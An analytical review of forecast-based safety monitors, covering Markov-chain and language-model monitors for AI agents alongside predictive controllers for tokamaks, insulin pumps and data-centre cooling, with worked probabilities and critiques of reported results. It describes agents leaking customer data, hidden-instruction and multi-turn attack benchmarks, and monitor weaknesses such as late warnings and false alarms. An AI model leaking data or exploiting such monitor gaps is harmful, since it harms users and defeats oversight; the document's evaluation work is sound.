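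A one-second forecast can be enough for a robot, because an arm can stop in a fraction of a second and the planned actions largely determine whether a grasp succeeds. ContactGuard, ReAP and Foresight use only actions the policy has already chosen, so they never have to predict what it will choose next.

An older monitor, from *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), does try to predict failure. It alternates the policy with a learned forward model to simulate how a run will continue, and it learns to recognize failure from the moments when people took over. The monitor is tied to that policy because the policy and the forward model train together and share one representation. Errors can also compound in its longer forecasts.

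## Can forecasts warn of a language-model agent's later violations?

The robot monitors made predictions about a second ahead, using movements that the policy had already chosen. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, usually choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. A task can take dozens of steps, and individually permitted steps can cause harm in combination.

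*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends the summary through an external email service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the message contains raw customer data.

A monitor that checks each step alone can miss a leak of customer data, because the agent is allowed both to read customer emails and to send messages. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps could block external messages once the agent has read customer data. That rule needs no forecast, but it acts only when the agent is about to send a message. A forecast could give a warning while the agent is still collecting the data.

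### From logged runs to a chance of violation

One way to forecast is with a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Building a monitor from logged runs takes four steps:

1. Describe each moment of a run by a few facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on. Moments with the same facts count as the same state.
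2. Count the moves between states. If 20 of 100 visits to a state led directly to a violation, the estimated probability is 0.2.
3. Compute the chance of ever reaching a violation from each state.
4. During a new run, look up the current state and raise an alarm if its chance is above a threshold.

Suppose the logged runs give these probabilities:

| From | To safe | To risky | To violation | To finished |
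|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Risky | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let S and R be the chances of an eventual violation from "safe" and "risky". Each is the average of the chances at the next step:

S = 0.6S + 0.1R
R = 0.2S + 0.4R + 0.2

The solution is S = 1/11, or about 9 percent, and R = 4/11, or about 36 percent. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm when the agent enters "risky".

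This monitor catches every violation, because a run has to pass through "risky" to reach one. But a quarter of all runs enter "risky", and 7 out of 11 of those finish safely. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm in 17.5 percent of the runs that end safely, even though its probabilities are exact. It also gives little warning, since in more than half of the runs that go from "risky" to a violation, the violation is the next step.

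### ProbGuard on household tasks

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, tested this kind of monitor on a simulated household agent run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One example rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They built a chain for each task from 30 logged runs.

The threshold θ is the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. When the chance drops below θ, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets the run continue. The last column, calculated from the first row, gives the completion rate if runs had been stopped at random until the unsafe share fell to the same level.

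| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 7.6% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 20.6% |

The monitor beats random stopping at every setting, so its forecasts contain information about which runs will go wrong. But the strictest setting, which prevents nearly all unsafe runs, also loses more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. Warning the agent works much better than stopping it, probably because the agent can often turn off the stove and continue the task.

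### ProbGuard's warning times

The paper reports warning times and false alarms only for Apollo, a self-driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written rules instead of a language model. The monitor again learned from 30 runs per scenario. Wang and Wei measured the average warning time in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and counted false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

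| θ | Warning time, shortest to longest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that flagged every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest warning time was 0.01 seconds, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute, so that warning would have arrived after the violation.

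### SafetyDrift's 357 runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori studied an agent run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They recorded 357 runs, averaging 8.3 steps each. They define the agent's state by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Rules assign each combination one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

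The study used 285 runs to build a separate chain for each of four task categories and tested the monitor on the other 72. The monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6 percent and raised false alarms in 38.2 percent of safe runs. The monitor ran on recorded runs and never intervened, so the study doesn't measure any effect on task completion.

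| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that used only a run's category might have detected violations as well as the chain did. The test set kept the proportions of categories and violations, so it should have contained about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging every run in those two categories and no others would catch 36 of the 38 violations and cause 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. These are exactly the results of the chain-based monitor, and the simpler monitor could warn before the first step. The paper doesn't compare the two, so the chain may have added nothing to detection.

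The labels probably inflate the violation rate too. A run counts as a violation if the agent reads sensitive data and then does something irreversible over a network. The label doesn't depend on an email's content, so a message with all the private details removed still counts. A task that requires reading a client's file and then writing to the client will almost always produce a violation under this rule.

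### Points of no return and certain violation

The paper calls a state a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85 percent. In communication tasks, the chance was 85.1 percent from the "mild" state and 96.9 percent from the "elevated" state. In the two technical categories, it was below 5 percent from every state.

This is a weaker condition than the point of no return defined earlier, because a monitor could still block the email at the last step. The label also depends on the cut-off, since "mild" meets it by a tenth of a percentage point on an estimate from about 80 runs of ten tasks. The difference between communication and technical tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but it may reflect how the team designed and labelled the tasks.

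The paper also states that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of the chain, which has no "finished" state. Removing "finished" from the worked example and rescaling the other probabilities raises the chance of a violation from 1/11 to 1. In the recorded data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and they base the monitor on the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps.

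### What the states leave out

A Markov chain's predictions depend only on its current state, so the state has to include any history that the predictions need. Wang and Wei handle deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. If a car has to stop within 100 time steps of seeing a yellow light, the state includes the number of steps remaining. This works for history that an engineer knows to be relevant, but every addition creates more states and leaves less data for each.

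In SafetyDrift, predictions of the next state were correct 75.3 percent of the time when based on the current state alone, 81.6 percent when based on the last two states, and 83.6 percent when based on the last three. Earlier states therefore add useful information. However, a monitor that used the last two states had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the original, as one would expect if the monitor's performance depended mostly on the task category.

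Leaving out the task category had a larger effect. In a single chain for all tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3 percent from "mild" states and 29.5 percent from "critical" ones. "Mild" states were especially common in the categories with the most violations, so the higher figure for "mild" reflected the risk of those tasks.

### A new model or a new task

As with the retrained policy earlier, the probabilities go out of date when the agent changes. If a new agent in the worked example goes from "risky" to a violation with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, and finishes correspondingly more often, the chance of an eventual violation from "risky" falls to 1/11, so on average ten out of eleven of the old monitor's alarms are false.

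Dhodapkar and Pishori compared Sonnet with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and found similar violation rates. But they had only 19 Haiku runs, about five per category, and they describe this evidence as preliminary. Even if an agent's true violation rate were 45 percent, five runs would contain no violations about one time in twenty. The main test doesn't cover new tasks. They split the data by run, so the same tasks almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets.

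### What the statistical guarantee covers

Under ProbGuard's theory, the driving chains need 185 to 1,016 runs for their estimated chance of violation to be within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 percent confidence. The household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that also allows for moves absent from the logs. Wang and Wei used 30 runs and say they aimed to test usefulness rather than certify the models. If none of 30 runs contains a violation, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

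Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. It assumes that the states retain the relevant history and that the monitored agent behaves like the one in the logs. An error of 0.1 can also matter near a threshold. With θ = 0.9, a monitor that estimates a 95 percent chance of staying safe doesn't intervene, though the true chance could be 85 percent.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

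A more cautious monitor can allow for sparse data by using a range for each probability. Suppose that, in the worked example, the probability of going from "risky" directly to a violation can only be estimated from the logs as between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of finishing adjusts so that the total stays at 1. The chance of an eventual violation is then between 2/11 and 6/11. With a threshold of 0.25, the cautious monitor raises an alarm because it uses the high end of this range, although the low end is below the threshold.

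*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges for systems whose true state the monitor can't observe directly. The monitor computes which states fit the sensor readings and reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow with more data. The training procedure collects extra runs near situations where the risk is still uncertain. If new data contradict a range, the method gives older data less weight.

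In a simulation of two moving robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, while one that used ranges almost never did. The ranges are most useful in rare situations. In a test built around such situations, the single-probability monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low because it had seen so few examples.

If the model includes all the relevant states, the method guarantees that the ranges converge on the true probabilities. When the team withheld some variables in a snakes-and-ladders test, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. The tests covered simulated aircraft, robots and board games, but not language-model agents. Ranges help when there are too few runs, but the true probability can still fall outside them if an agent's history is missing or its model suddenly changes.

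### Asking a language model what will happen next

Because a Markov chain needs logs of similar tasks, several 2026 monitors instead use a language model as the forward model. The language model already has some general knowledge of what happens when someone deletes a log file or presses "buy".

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) have a language model predict the next screen and describe in general terms how the proposed action will affect the rest of the task. They avoid simulating many steps in sequence because they consider it unreliable when the interface can change or an attacker can interfere. If the predicted result breaks a safety rule, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and plan.

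With the SafePred monitor, the share of runs that followed the rules on 100 computer tasks rose from 87 to 99 percent, and task success rose from 22 to 35 percent. The percentages imply that 44 of these tasks tested delayed harm. On those, rule-following rose from 41 tasks to all 44, so the evidence on delayed harm is a difference of three tasks. With a general safety instruction in the prompt, the agent also followed the rules on all 44 but completed only one task. The paper reports 35 percent success for SafePred on the delayed-harm tasks, but its other figures imply 25 percent, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without the monitor.

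*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts one step ahead for agents that operate a phone. Its model correctly answered 76.2 percent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2 percent for people. In a separate test on complete runs, it flagged 79 percent of unsafe runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40 percent of safe ones.

SeerGuard can also refuse a request before the agent starts. The paper's combined scores imply that the full system cut a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent's completion of high-risk tasks from 46 to 16 percent. Its completion of low-risk tasks fell from 93 to 69 percent.

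### How accuracy changes with the horizon

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called Vanguard to write a short forecast of the rest of a run and then judge whether the run is safe. They tested it on only the first part of each run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an attack or an unsafe plan succeeded.

| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo (hidden instructions) | AgentLAB (attacks over many turns) | LPS-Bench (unsafe planning) | Average |
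|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 16.6 | 28.8 | 84.2 | 43.2 |
| First 25% | 14.1 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 28.0 |
| First 50% | 7.2 | 17.3 | 27.9 | 17.5 |
| First 75% | 6.2 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| All | 5.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

Vanguard prevents about a third of the harm when it sees a quarter of the run, and about five-sixths when it sees the whole run. A monitor that sees less also has fewer chances to intervene, so these figures don't quite measure how accuracy changes with horizon. Forecasting seems to help. With the whole run visible, a version trained without it averaged 14.9 percent, about twice Vanguard's 7.2, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

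Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured the horizon more directly. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether a particular action, up to six steps ahead in office tasks and up to three in household tasks, would break a rule. The proposed action counted as the first step. Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never warns is right 90 percent of the time.

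The test is stricter than monitoring requires. A model that correctly predicts a leak but places it at step four instead of step three gets both steps wrong, even though a warning can be useful without identifying the exact step.

### Whether the forecast changes what the agent does

Zhao and colleagues also used the forecasts to block actions during live runs. In office tasks, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four agents, but task completion fell for three of them. In household tasks, only one of the four completed more tasks safely. Blocking used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in office tasks and three times as many in household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to consult the forecast and whether to follow it, two agents' safety scores fell in the office tasks.

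For one agent, they then altered the forecasts. These are its scores in office tasks:

| What the agent receives | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast, which can block actions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

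Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the forecast is corrupted. But with the unrelated explanation, the monitor still blocked actions according to the original verdict, so this result mainly shows that the explanation helps the agent find another way to finish the task. The reversed forecast has the highest safety score because it stops the agent from carrying out harmless actions, so the agent gets little done and causes little harm.

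Trying the action in a copy shows its immediate result without prediction error, but this was no safer than using the forecast. More accurate one-step forecasts would therefore probably not have helped this agent much. In the customer-feedback example, such a test would show only that the agent had read some emails.

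## What happened when forecasts guided control of plasma, insulin and cooling?

Fusion experiments, insulin pumps and data centres have all used controllers that act on forecasts in real operation, so their results include the effects of acting on a forecast as well as its accuracy. It is harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the forecast, because a new controller often also has more sensors, more equipment to adjust or a different goal than the one it replaces. Measuring the forecast's contribution requires comparing two controllers that differ only in the forecast.

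### Keeping a plasma from tearing

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hydrogen plasma hot enough for fusion. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but can make the plasma unstable. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, and the plasma loses energy. The plasma may then collapse, which is called a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

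Under the conditions planned for ITER, a tear often leads to a disruption before the controls can suppress it, so a useful warning has to come before the tear. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to steer clear of the instability and tested it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The training worked as follows:

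1. A neural network learned from past DIII-D runs to predict the plasma pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, together with "tearability", a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of a tear at that moment.
2. In each training step, the policy received a plasma state measured in a past experiment and chose the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. The network then predicted the result.
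3. If the predicted tearability T was below a threshold k, the reward was the predicted pressure. Otherwise it was k − T, which is never positive.

Suppose the threshold k is 0.5. Settings with a predicted pressure of 2.0 (in normalised units) and a tearability of 0.4 earn a reward of 2.0. Settings that raise the pressure to 2.2 and the tearability to 0.6 earn −0.1. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure only while tearability stays within the threshold. Each training step starts from a measured state, so forecast errors can't compound. During an experiment, the policy acts on the current measurements without running the forward model, so forecasts influence its actions only through what it learned in training.

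The forecast horizon is about as long as the delays in the control loop. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), a change in beam power takes about 10 milliseconds to affect the plasma, and some temperature and density profiles update only every 20 milliseconds. A 25-millisecond forecast would be too short for the machine's steerable heating mirrors, which take about 100 milliseconds to respond.

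These are the main runs, with times measured from the start of each run:

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tear at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |

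Only the most cautious learned controller failed. It kept the tearability low by cutting the beam power, and often reached the minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. When the instability approached, the controller could not cut the power any further. Later analysis found that the forward model could have predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The training had left out the minimum, so the policy never learned to keep the power far enough above it to allow for later cuts.

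The same kind of analysis showed that the model could have predicted the tear in the conventional run 200 milliseconds ahead. Since the model was trained to predict only 25 milliseconds ahead, its forecasts must have reflected early signs of instability, as the one-step forecasts of the robot monitor ReAP did. But warnings found afterwards in two failed runs don't show how often the model would raise false alarms. The score is also sensitive to measurement error, changing by about 20 percent on average when the electron density was off by 10 percent.

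Before the learned controller took over, every run in that session except the low-pressure one ended in a disruption. Afterwards, only two runs did, the k = 0.2 run and one in which control of the plasma current failed for unrelated reasons. However, the order of the runs was not random, and the use of a forecast was not the only difference between the controllers. The learned controller responded to five measured profiles of the plasma and adjusted the beams and the shape together, while the conventional one aimed for a fixed pressure.

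The team could have isolated the effect of the forecast by training a second policy on the present tearability instead of the predicted one. An earlier controller switched the beams according to the present risk, but it ran in plasma that was less prone to tearing, so its results are not a fair comparison. Seo and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of an action should help because, in some plasma states, more beam power lowers the risk of a tear, and a rule that always cuts the power would raise it.

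### Planning a whole plasma run in advance

Later work has also used learned models to plan a run before it starts. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025), a learning algorithm chose the settings for eight DIII-D runs, and four avoided a tear. Of past runs of this type, 77 percent had a tear. If each new run had the historical 23 percent chance of staying stable, four or more of the eight would do so about 9 percent of the time. The result is encouraging but could be luck. The mean stable time rose from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds. Unlike the 25-millisecond policy, this method can't respond to a surprise during the run.

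*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) presents a method for planning the shutdown of a plasma at another tokamak, TCV. Its forward model combines physics equations with a neural network, because purely neural models often need data from thousands of runs. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a common software framework for such methods. Five kinds of machine-learning control experiment have already used the framework, including one that pairs a learned tearing predictor with a simple rule-based controller.

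### Stopping insulin before glucose is low

An insulin pump typically forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, although a dose takes about 79 minutes to reach its strongest effect. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, if the user of a MiniMed 640G, a commercial pump, sets a low limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump suspends insulin when glucose is below 130 mg/dL and the 30-minute forecast is 80 mg/dL or lower. It resumes delivery within two hours.

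Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. The forecast for half an hour ahead is 80, so the pump stops. Glucose would reach the limit of 60 in 50 minutes, so the 20 mg/dL margin adds 20 minutes to the warning. But a dose given just before the pump stopped would still be gaining strength then, because it takes 79 minutes to reach full strength.

*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 42-night randomised trial of predictive suspension. The predictor ran on a bedside laptop. It was a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, rather than a trained neural network.

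| Age group | Participants | Low glucose | Mornings above 180 mg/dL, with suspension and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 14 | 45 | A reading below 60 on 21% of nights, compared with 33% | 27% and 21% |
| 11 to 14 | 45 | Time below 70 about half as long | 42% and 32% |
| 4 to 10 | 37 | Time below 70 about half as long | – |

A measure that combines the depth and duration of low glucose fell by 81 percent in the oldest group, but both older groups had more mornings with high glucose. Ketones, a sign of too little insulin, did not increase significantly, and there were no serious adverse events.

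The trial is good evidence that predictive suspension prevents lows, but a pump with this feature differs from one without it in two ways. It stops insulin without anyone having to wake up, and it does so before a low occurs. Earlier pumps already stopped automatically once the sensor detected a low. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* notes that this makes a low less severe but doesn't prevent it.

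Comparing predictive suspension with suspension at a detected low would come closer to isolating the forecast's effect, but the trigger level matters too. A pump that stopped whenever glucose fell to 80 would act earlier than one that stopped at 60, without any forecast. It would stop needlessly when glucose was steady at 79 and too late when glucose was falling fast. A trial that isolated the forecast's effect would therefore set a predictive pump and a fixed-threshold pump to withhold the same total insulin and compare the number of lows.

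There is more evidence on automatic suspension in general. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, 10 of them randomised, with 1,130 participants and durations from two weeks to a year. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more.

Without a control group, even a detailed record of insulin suspensions can't show how good the forecasts were. Of the 59 suspensions that Pinsker and colleagues observed, only 5 involved low glucose. Each of the other 54 could have been a false alarm or a low that the pump prevented. These can't be told apart afterwards, because stopping the insulin changes the glucose levels that would have tested the forecast. The researchers had also raised the background insulin overnight to make the pump suspend, so the number of suspensions doesn't represent ordinary use.

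### Neural networks that dose insulin

Neural networks have begun to replace or supplement model predictive control in insulin pumps. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes Pryor and colleagues' pilot trial of a controller called AIDANET. Six adults spent one week on AIDANET and one week on their usual commercial system, in random order.

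Mean glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 with usual care. This difference is weak evidence that either is better, because the study had six people and each spent one week on each system. When the participants did not announce their meals, AIDANET kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7 percent of the time. A simplified way of announcing meals raised this to 70.5 percent.

AIDANET's network closely copies an existing dosing algorithm. In a check on past data, 99 percent of its small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. The network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. The trial therefore supports running such a controller on very small hardware, but it doesn't test whether a neural network forecasts or doses better than the algorithm it copies.

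In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used a network to detect unannounced meals, which forecasts of glucose and insulin miss, and to recommend a dose. It detected 83 percent of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, and about one in six of its detections was false. Insulin takes another 79 minutes to reach its strongest effect, so the dose would peak about 105 minutes after the meal began.

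A randomised crossover trial compared this system with model predictive control over the four hours after unannounced meals. One measure, the total rise in glucose over that period, did not differ significantly between the two. This trial comes closer than the AIDANET trial to testing the learned component, because the competing controller also uses a forecast. But the learned component detects meals that have already happened, so even a large benefit would provide little evidence about predicting them.

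### Cooling a server floor

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling units blow cold air through the aisles between them. Strong cooling is safe but wasteful, since a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. The usual controller is PID, a feedback rule that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, replaced PID controllers on a large Google server floor. Each PID controller had adjusted one cooling unit to regulate the temperature of the air leaving it. This was a surrogate for the temperature beside the servers, which matters more but responds more slowly and depends on several units at once. The new controller used a forward model to regulate the temperature beside the servers directly.

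The forward model was linear and predicted the next readings from the last five, taken 30 seconds apart. The team trained it on three hours of data collected while the controller changed the fans and valves at random. For safety, they kept every fan and valve within a range known from past operation and limited how much each setting could change in one step. Every 30 seconds, the controller made a new plan for the next L steps. The paper doesn't give a value for L.

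Before comparing their controller with PID, Lazic and colleagues ran it with three versions of the forward model, each for about a day. They calculated costs using the controller's own formula for power and water use, at times when temperature and air pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data for the forward model | Average cost | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110.2 | – |
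| One week of PID operation | 117.9 | +7% |
| Three hours of a controller that always chose what looked best | 140.4 | +27% |

This is the cleanest test of forecasting among these cases, because only the controller's model changed. Weather and server load varied between the days, but the ranking was the same in all four combinations of warm or cool water and high or low load. The week of PID data contained 56 times as many readings as either three-hour set but produced a worse controller. PID control had kept the air a fixed amount warmer than the water, so a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone, without learning how the fans and valves affected it.

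The comparison with PID itself is less clear. One day of predictive control scored 18 percent lower than a week of PID on the formula the controller minimizes, but it cost only 6 percent less. Directly controlling the temperature beside the servers increased that saving to about 9 percent. PID was still cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low.

Lazic and colleagues attribute the potential saving to adjusting all the units together and running slightly closer to the limits. They ignored thermal lag in the cost analysis because conditions were mostly steady and the settings changed little. Forecasting the delayed effects of a change can't add much under those conditions, so coordination between the units probably explains more of the saving than prediction does.

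### A forecast that ignored the controls

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from Google's data centres to a university campus and a building with shops and homes. Every five minutes, a set of neural networks evaluated up to 100,000 possible settings, predicting each one's energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded settings that seemed likely to break a limit, with an extra margin where the networks' predictions differed. It usually chose the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use.

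The experimental design was stronger than most. The team alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one for three months, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. Comparing hours with similar weather and load, they found savings of 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other.

The forecast covered 15 minutes, which was too short for one of the most important decisions, when to turn chillers (large cooling machines) on or off. A chiller could switch only once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller would have had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. Luo and colleagues left this decision to hand-written rules. They didn't control the order in which the chillers start, because its effects last for weeks.

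An early version of the networks had low prediction errors but did not use the controller's actions. The old controller had rarely varied some settings, so the networks could predict its records well from the other readings alone. The team therefore altered one setting and tested whether the predictions changed in the right direction and by the right amount. They chose networks by this test, even when ordinary prediction error increased, and trained later versions only on data from the learned controller.

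A forecast used for control must predict how the outcome will differ between two actions, and accuracy on past records doesn't guarantee that it can. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers in this field rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves.

### Later savings in data centres

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in China. A learned thermal model shaped the policy's representation of the room, and the policy chose fan speeds and valve openings every five minutes. In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the air beside the servers never exceeded the 25°C limit.

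The reported saving of 14 to 21 percent applies only to the units that blow the air, not to the chillers and pumps that supply them. Under PID control, the units in one room used 4.3 to 4.4 percent as much energy as the servers. This fell to 3.4 percent when the policy controlled every unit, a saving of about 1 percent of the servers' consumption. These figures compare one day in November with parts of two days in May, but the policy also did better at every server load in a June and July test that ran each controller for two weeks.

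The policy coordinated the units and relied more on cold water and less on fans. Quick reactions can explain little of the saving, because the system smooths its commands by sending the average of the policy's latest five choices, which are on average ten minutes old.

Meta took its forward model from physics. In *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), Meta describes a policy that learned in a simulation of the building and has controlled airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) compares model predictive control with PID on the same workload. These are the savings:

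| Study | Saving | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | 6 to 9% | Cost of power and water on the server floor | A week of PID |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy for the chiller plant | Existing rules, on alternate days |
| Meta | 20% and 4% | Fan energy, and water | Existing control |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14 to 21% | Energy for the air units, relative to the servers | PID at similar loads |
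| *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management* | 28% | Cooling energy | PID on the same workload |

The percentages can't be ranked because each has a different denominator. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns operators about this, and notes that the field's best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40 percent less cooling energy. Even with an identical workload, the 28 percent saving can't be credited to the forecast alone, because the PID controller only corrects the temperature, while model predictive control can also include the cost of energy in its plan.

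### When the heat arrives in seconds

Thermal lag matters more in liquid-cooled AI data centres, where thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling controllers, a PID controller that waits for the coolant to warm up responds three to five minutes late. Phaidra's learned controller instead reads the electrical power of the server racks and adjusts the cooling before the coolant temperature fully responds. Phaidra reports that, in tests on production systems, its controller responded in under 10 seconds and reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 percent compared with a well-tuned PID controller.

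The learned controller used rack power as advance information about a disturbance, but the PID controller in the comparison responded only to coolant temperature. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of the extra signal. Another test could give the PID controller a fixed rule that increases cooling in proportion to rack power. If that controller also removed most of the overshoot, the improvement would come mainly from the rack power signal.

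## When should a monitor act on a forecast?

Stopping a run loses the work even if the run would have succeeded, so a monitor that can stop runs needs a rule for when a forecast justifies stopping. A cooling controller, by contrast, can act on every forecast because changing a fan speed does little harm.

Let p be the forecast probability of harm, L the loss if harm occurs, c the cost of intervening and e the effectiveness, meaning the chance that the intervention prevents the harm. Intervening pays on average if

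p × e × L > c, or p > c / (e × L).

Suppose acting loses 1 unit of value, the bad outcome loses 10, and acting prevents 80% of that loss. The monitor should then act when the forecast probability of the bad outcome exceeds 0.125. If delay reduces the preventable share to 30%, the threshold rises to 0.33. At 10% it reaches 1, and no forecast can justify acting. A monitor should therefore require a higher probability before acting as a run nears its point of no return. Conformal calibration sets a threshold without accounting for these losses.

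A false alarm can also cost more than a correct one. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, give the example of a bank that blocks a credit card on suspicion of fraud. If the suspicion is wrong, the bank pays for a new card and may also lose the customer. With an extra cost k for each unnecessary intervention, their cost model implies the threshold

p > (c + k) / (e × L + k).

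If k is 2, the two thresholds rise from 0.125 and 0.33 to 0.3 and 0.6.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 5 percent of an agent's runs fail. A monitor catches 80 percent of the failures and flags 10 percent of the good runs. In 1,000 runs, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 40 | 10 |
| Would succeed | 95 | 855 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 (30 percent) are real. That is above the 0.125 threshold for acting early but below the 0.33 threshold for acting late. Early interventions prevent 32 failures, saving 320 at a cost of 135. Late interventions prevent 12, saving 120 at the same cost.

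Whether to act on a forecast also depends on how often the agent fails. If developers improve the agent until only 1 percent of runs fail, the same monitor raises 107 alarms per 1,000 runs, and only 8 of them (7 percent) are correct. At that rate, even early action is no longer worthwhile, although the monitor is as accurate as before.

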